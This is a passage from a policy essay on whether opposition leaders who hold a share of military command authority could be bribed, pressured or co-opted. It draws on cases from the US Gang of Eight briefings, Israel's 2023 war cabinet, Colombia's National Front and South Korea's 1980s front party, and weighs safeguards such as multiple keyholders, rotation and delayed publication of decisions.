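Historians could test the fear of removal by listing every leader since 1990 who held a guaranteed security post while belonging to a rival party. They would record whether each leader could block orders, and when and how the leader lost the post. If governments detained leaders with real vetoes more often than leaders with only a seat, a cryptographic share would put its holder in more danger. The historians would have to account for the tendency of vetoes to go to the leaders whom governments already fear most.

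## Would opposition leaders collude or be co-opted?

A government that wants an opposition leader's signature doesn't need to arrest anyone if the leader is willing to sign. The machines would accept the order, and outsiders would think the system was working. Consent could become worthless in four ways:

- In a corrupt bargain, the leader approves an unlawful order in return for money, office or safety.
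- In silent acquiescence, the leader has doubts but lets the order through, perhaps for lack of information or fear of blame.
- In absorption, the leader joins the government and comes to share its interests.
- In a front party, the leader was never a real opponent, because the ruling party created or controls the opposition.

### The price of a bargain

Suppose an opposition leader has a 40% chance of winning the next election. The government offers the leader a share of power after a seizure, and the leader thinks it has a 50% chance of keeping its word. A leader who cared only about power would want a share of more than 80%, since half of 80% is 40%. Few people planning a seizure would offer that much. A leader with only a 10% chance of winning would settle for a little over 20%.

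A weak opposition leader can be bribed for much less than a strong one. Principles and fear of exposure would increase the bribe needed, and threats would reduce it. If the briber paid cash in advance, the leader wouldn't have to worry about broken promises.

### The secret briefings after 2001

Opposition leaders can silently acquiesce without striking any bargain. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush let the National Security Agency (NSA) intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. On October 25, officials briefed the four leaders of the congressional intelligence committees, including two Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and Bob Graham. The NSA counted 17 congressional briefings before the press revealed the programme in December 2005. Michael Hayden, who ran the agency for most of that time, said that nobody at the briefings had suggested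 stopping the programme.

The Democrats remembered being told much less than the administration implied. According to CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*, Graham recalled being told about a technical change in foreign surveillance, not a programme aimed at people in the United States. Tom Daschle and Harry Reid, who each led the Senate Democrats during the period, said officials had left out important details.

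Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter after a briefing on July 17, 2003. Rockefeller could not consult his staff or a lawyer, and wrote that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities" (Media Matters, 2006). Emptywheel (2008) calls the July 17 briefing his second, but his staff told reporters it was his first (UPI, 2005). He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The journalist James Risen, quoted by EFF, found no evidence that Cheney replied.

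The CIA's interrogation programme led to a similar dispute. In August 2002, the agency used waterboarding, which simulates drowning, on Abu Zubaydah, a suspected al-Qaeda member, at least 83 times, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2009). On September 4, the CIA briefed Pelosi and Porter Goss, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee. In *Speaker Pelosi Remarks About Briefing On Enhanced Interrogation Techniques* (2009), Pelosi said officials had told her that waterboarding was not in use and had promised to inform Congress if that changed.

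Leon Panetta, the CIA's director under Barack Obama, replied that the agency's records showed it had given a truthful briefing on techniques "that had been employed" (Los Angeles Times' *Panetta disputes Pelosi’s charge*). But the CIA's chart of briefings did not specify whether this one covered waterboarding (Los Angeles Times' *Leaders were told of CIA’s methods*).

Pelosi learned more in February 2003, when her aide Michael Sheehy reportedly attended a briefing on waterboarding for Jane Harman, who had taken over Pelosi's committee post (Roll Call, *Pelosi Aide Reportedly Present at CIA Briefing*, 2009). Harman wrote to the CIA to raise concerns and urged it not to destroy a videotape of Abu Zubaydah, but the agency destroyed its interrogation tapes in 2005. Pelosi left the protest to Harman and later said that "no letter could change the policy" and that her job was to help Democrats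 win Congress and the White House.

### Consent or lack of means

Republicans argued that the Democrats had consented. Pat Roberts, the Senate committee's chairman, said he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years (Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*). Cheney suggested that Rockefeller had written the letter to protect himself (The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*). After the surveillance was exposed, Harman openly defended it as essential to national security. CBS News found no record that Pelosi had objected to the interrogation methods.

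The experience of the government's own lawyers supports the other reading, that the Democrats had little means to object. Until 2003, a single lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the Justice Department's legal opinions on the surveillance programme. Two other lawyers then gained access and found serious flaws in his work, although both served in Bush's administration. They had legal training and months to study the documents. The Democrats in Congress had no such help and may have missed flaws that a good lawyer would have found.

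On March 10, 2004, after the Justice Department refused to certify parts of the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme, the White House called in the Gang of Eight, the leaders of both parties in Congress and on its intelligence committees. Nobody from the Justice Department attended to explain its objections. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, later said the consensus was to continue, but Pelosi, Rockefeller and Daschle denied that there had been any consensus. Bush renewed the programme the next morning without the department's approval.

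Congressional leaders' lack of means to assess or challenge secret programs explains their silence about surveillance better than their silence about interrogation. By February 2003, Pelosi could decide whether she opposed waterboarding without technical advice. She and her colleagues could have spoken about it on the floor of Congress without risking prosecution, but they had promised to keep it secret and would have been accused of helping al-Qaeda.

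With a command share, silence would block an order instead of letting it through. But a frightened or poorly informed leader might still sign.

Researchers could test the two explanations by briefing former legislators on an invented programme with a hidden legal flaw and letting half of them consult a lawyer. If those with access to a lawyer objected much more often, better support would be worth the extra risk of leaks. If access made little difference, political fear would be the more likely explanation.

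### Benny Gantz in the war cabinet

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Benny Gantz, a former army chief who led the opposition National Unity party, agreed to join Benjamin Netanyahu's government. His main demand was a small war cabinet. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Case for a Lean, Unified Wartime Cabinet*, two or three votes in the existing ten-member security cabinet would have given his party no influence on the war.

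The war cabinet's full members were Netanyahu, Gantz and the defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Gadi Eisenkot, another former army chief from Gantz's party, and Netanyahu's ally Ron Dermer sat as observers. The Knesset approved the new government by 66 votes to 4, according to All Israel News' *Israeli Knesset approves war cabinet, opposition leader Lapid refuses to join*.

Accounts of the war cabinet's powers differ. All Israel News reported that the war cabinet could give operational orders and expand the aims of the war, while the Israel Democracy Institute understood that the larger cabinet still made the main decisions and the war cabinet carried them out. Gantz had no formal veto in either body.

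Yair Lapid, the official opposition leader, stayed out. He objected to the far-right ministers Itamar Ben Gvir and Bezalel Smotrich, expected the two cabinets to fight each other, and did not believe the people responsible for the failure of October 7 could fix it. He predicted that Gantz and Eisenkot would only be able to give advice (Israel National News). Lapid promised to support the war effort from outside, and Netanyahu and Gantz kept a seat open for him.

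Gantz may have influenced a major decision on his first day. On October 11, Israel nearly launched a surprise attack on Hezbollah in Lebanon. Aircraft were already in the air, and other ministers had to wait in a hallway until Gantz and Eisenkot had signed the agreement to join, according to The Jewish Press (2023). Eisenkot later said his and Gantz's presence had prevented "a grave strategic mistake" (L'Orient Today).

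Gallant wanted the attack and blamed Netanyahu and the Biden administration for rejecting it, calling it the greatest missed security opportunity in Israel's history (L'Orient Today's *Gallant reveals rejected plan for large-scale attack against Hezbollah*). Netanyahu might have refused anyway, and The Jerusalem Post considered it unclear whether Gantz and Eisenkot or Washington had swayed him. Minutes from that day might show whether Gantz and Eisenkot changed his mind or supported a decision he had already made.

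In April 2024, Smotrich, a minister outside the war cabinet, had more influence than Gantz. When Netanyahu was about to present a plan for a truce in Gaza, Smotrich warned that such a deal would bring down the government. *How Netanyahu Prolonged the War in Gaza to Stay in Power* reports that Netanyahu denied the plan existed and told his advisers not to present it. Netanyahu needed the far right's votes to stay in office, but had a majority without Gantz.

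Gantz's presence helped Netanyahu politically. Natan Sachs, an expert on Israeli politics, told Lawfare that it made the government look like a consensus government and quietened some of the protests. In May, Gantz issued an ultimatum with six demands, which Netanyahu rejected. Gantz left the war cabinet on June 9, and Netanyahu dissolved it a week later (The Conversation). When he left, Gantz accused Netanyahu of putting "political survival" ahead of the country's security (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Centrist Benny Gantz quit Israel’s war cabinet over frustrations with Benjamin Netanyahu* (2024)).

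Joining the war cabinet had different political consequences for Gantz and Eisenkot. Gantz withdrew from the election in October 2026, eight days before the vote (Karni, *From potential prime minister to election dropout*, 2026). His party had consistently polled below the threshold for winning seats (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel Election 2026*, 2026). Eisenkot, who had since founded his own party, announced on December 6 that he had enough votes to replace Netanyahu as prime minister (Al-Monitor, *Israel's Eisenkot says he can unseat Netanyahu after down-to-wire talks*, 2026).

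A law that gives the opposition a share of military command should take that share away from any leader who joins the government. In Israel, Lapid would then have kept the share. The rule works less well when every large party joins the government. During Britain's coalition government in the Second World War, successive Labour members of Parliament acted as leader of the opposition while their own party's leader, Clement Attlee, sat in the war cabinet.

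### Rival parties as a cartel

Parties can also cooperate against outsiders without governing together. In 1995, the political scientists Richard Katz and Peter Mair argued that established parties in Western Europe increasingly behaved like a cartel, a group of firms that limits competition. As the parties lost members, they came to rely on public money, under laws they wrote themselves. Losing an election then hurt them less, because a defeated party kept its subsidies and many of its staff. The parties therefore shared an interest in protecting these benefits and keeping newcomers out, even if their leaders never explicitly agreed to do so.

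Critics replied that new parties still won seats and that any established party could gain votes by breaking with the others. But even a milder version of the thesis would be a problem for shared command, because if two established parties hold all the keys, both may be willing to use force against a third.

Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives formed a much more explicit cartel. From the late 1940s, their supporters fought a conflict that killed around 200,000 people, and General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla seized power in 1953. The parties' leaders then negotiated the National Front, which governed from 1958 to 1974. The parties alternated the presidency every four years and divided the cabinet, the courts and the seats in Congress equally. Most laws needed a two-thirds vote.

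This structure made the bargain easier to trust because each party knew when its turn in the presidency would come and could block the other's laws in the meantime. Killings between Liberals and Conservatives largely stopped within a few years.

No other party could hold office, so outsiders had to run as dissident Liberals or Conservatives. This exclusion, disputes over land and the example of Cuba's revolution encouraged communist guerrilla movements, which grew in the 1960s. In April 1970, Rojas ran for president as a dissident Conservative and lost by about 63,000 votes, and his supporters alleged fraud. The Liberal president, Carlos Lleras Restrepo, protected the official Conservative candidate's victory by imposing a curfew and confining Rojas to his house. A new guerrilla group, M-19, named itself after the date of the election.

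Colombia's National Front left the defence ministry to generals, so it didn't test shared command. But if the army had needed signatures from both parties to act in 1970, both would have had a reason to sign.

Colombia's National Front supports Katz and Mair's claim that rivals can unite to exclude others, but not their explanation, because it grew out of a civil conflict and a dictatorship rather than a slow decline in party membership. Researchers could test whether ordinary parties would misuse shared command authority in the same way by examining how established parties vote on election rules and emergency powers aimed at newcomers. If they usually vote together against newcomers, a court or a smaller party should also hold a share.

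### An opposition created by the government

General Chun Doo-hwan took power in South Korea after a coup in December 1979. His government dissolved the existing parties and banned more than 500 politicians from politics. Intelligence officers then helped set up a new opposition party, the Democratic Korea Party. It won 81 of 276 seats in the March 1981 election, and Chun's party won 151. Critics called it the ruling party's "second company", as if the two parties were units of one battalion. A law giving a key to the largest opposition party would have given it to the Democratic Korea Party.

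The front did not survive real competition. After Chun lifted most of the bans, returning politicians founded the New Korea Democratic Party in January 1985. Less than a month later, it won 67 seats to the Democratic Korea Party's 35, and most of the older party's legislators soon defected to it.

A ruling party can also take over an existing opposition party. In 2020, Venezuela's Supreme Court replaced the leaders of three major opposition parties and gave the new leaders the parties' names and ballot symbols. A law could guard against this by keeping the opposition's existing keyholders in place whenever the state bans a leading opponent or changes a party's leadership, until an independent court has ruled. That rule would have failed in Venezuela, where the government controlled the court.

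Front parties are harder to recognise in a democracy, because a moderate may cooperate with the government out of conviction. In Israel's 2026 campaign, Lapid called Gantz's party a "satellite" of Netanyahu's. Gantz's party replied that Lapid had counted Knesset seats after October 7 instead of joining the emergency government (Israel National News). Secret funding or instructions from the ruling party would be much better evidence of a front than willingness to compromise.

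### More keyholders and rotation

An opposition party could make its share of authority harder to corrupt by dividing it among several people. Suppose that anyone who receives a corrupt offer has a 30% chance of reporting it. A government that needs one person's signature runs a 30% risk of exposure, but if it needs signatures from two of three people, the risk rises to at least 1 − 0.7², or 51%. However, all three would also have access to secrets, so if each had a 1% chance of leaking an operation, the total risk of a leak would rise from 1% to about 3%.

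That would be an acceptable drawback in a check on domestic deployments, which soon become visible anyway, but a more serious one for a raid abroad. It would not prevent a bargain like Colombia's, which benefited the leaders of both parties. Records of bribery investigations could show how often people report bribe offers, and whether they report them less often when they owe their jobs to someone who has already accepted one.

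To protect AI companies, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) combines a second signature with background checks and close monitoring of staff who have sensitive access. An opposition leader could not safely accept such monitoring from the government's security services, because they would learn whom to pressure.

Rotation would make it harder for a government to know whom to co-opt. Suppose an opposition party has 12 possible keyholders, and the system draws three at random for each order, two of whom must approve it. If the government had co-opted two of the 12, the chance that both would be drawn is less than 5%. It would need to co-opt six for an even chance of getting two approvals. Only the three people drawn would read the order, which limits the risk of leaks, but all 12 would have to be reachable.

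Rotation also causes committees to lose knowledge. Pelosi says the CIA promised her in September 2002 to report any future waterboarding, but Harman had taken over the committee post by the time the news came. A newcomer may not notice that an official has broken a promise to a predecessor. In 2004 the Senate dropped its eight-year limit on intelligence committee service, while the House kept a limit for its own committee. Historians with access to both committees' files could check whether newer members objected more often than experienced ones, and whether their objections were as well informed.

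### Alternates and delayed publication

A co-opted leader would probably choose alternates who were also compliant. Party members could elect the alternates instead, but a government might enrol its own supporters in the party to influence the vote. Restricting the vote to people who had joined at least a year earlier would make this slower and more visible.

If elected alternates needed security clearances, the government could also reject the most independent of them. Choosing alternates from among legislators would help avoid this in the United States, where members of Congress do not need ordinary security clearances. Parties could compare elected and appointed alternates in exercises that included unlawful orders. If the elected alternates refused those orders no more often than the appointed ones, the extra vote would add little protection.

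A written record would protect honest leaders and expose dishonest ones. Rockefeller had to write his own record, and the CIA's chart was too vague to settle what Pelosi had heard. For each order, the government and the opposition leader could sign a description of what the government disclosed and what the leader asked and decided. A court could keep a copy that neither side could alter, and publish it after a fixed delay.

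Publishing a leader's decisions before the next election would let voters punish the leader for approving something unlawful, but some foreign operations would still need to be secret at that point. For those, the court could publish the decision first and withhold names and methods until later. Decisions about deployments at home should need little or no delay. The record would deter a leader from making a corrupt bargain to support a seizure of power only if the leader expected the seizure to fail, since a successful plotter could stop the court from publishing anything.

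Leaders might also refuse necessary orders because they fear later publication. A trial could use real but less dangerous decisions, such as approving surveillance budgets, and compare refusals when decisions stay secret permanently with refusals when they are published after two years. Independent reviewers would have to judge which refusals were justified, because leaders might refuse more often out of either courage or caution.
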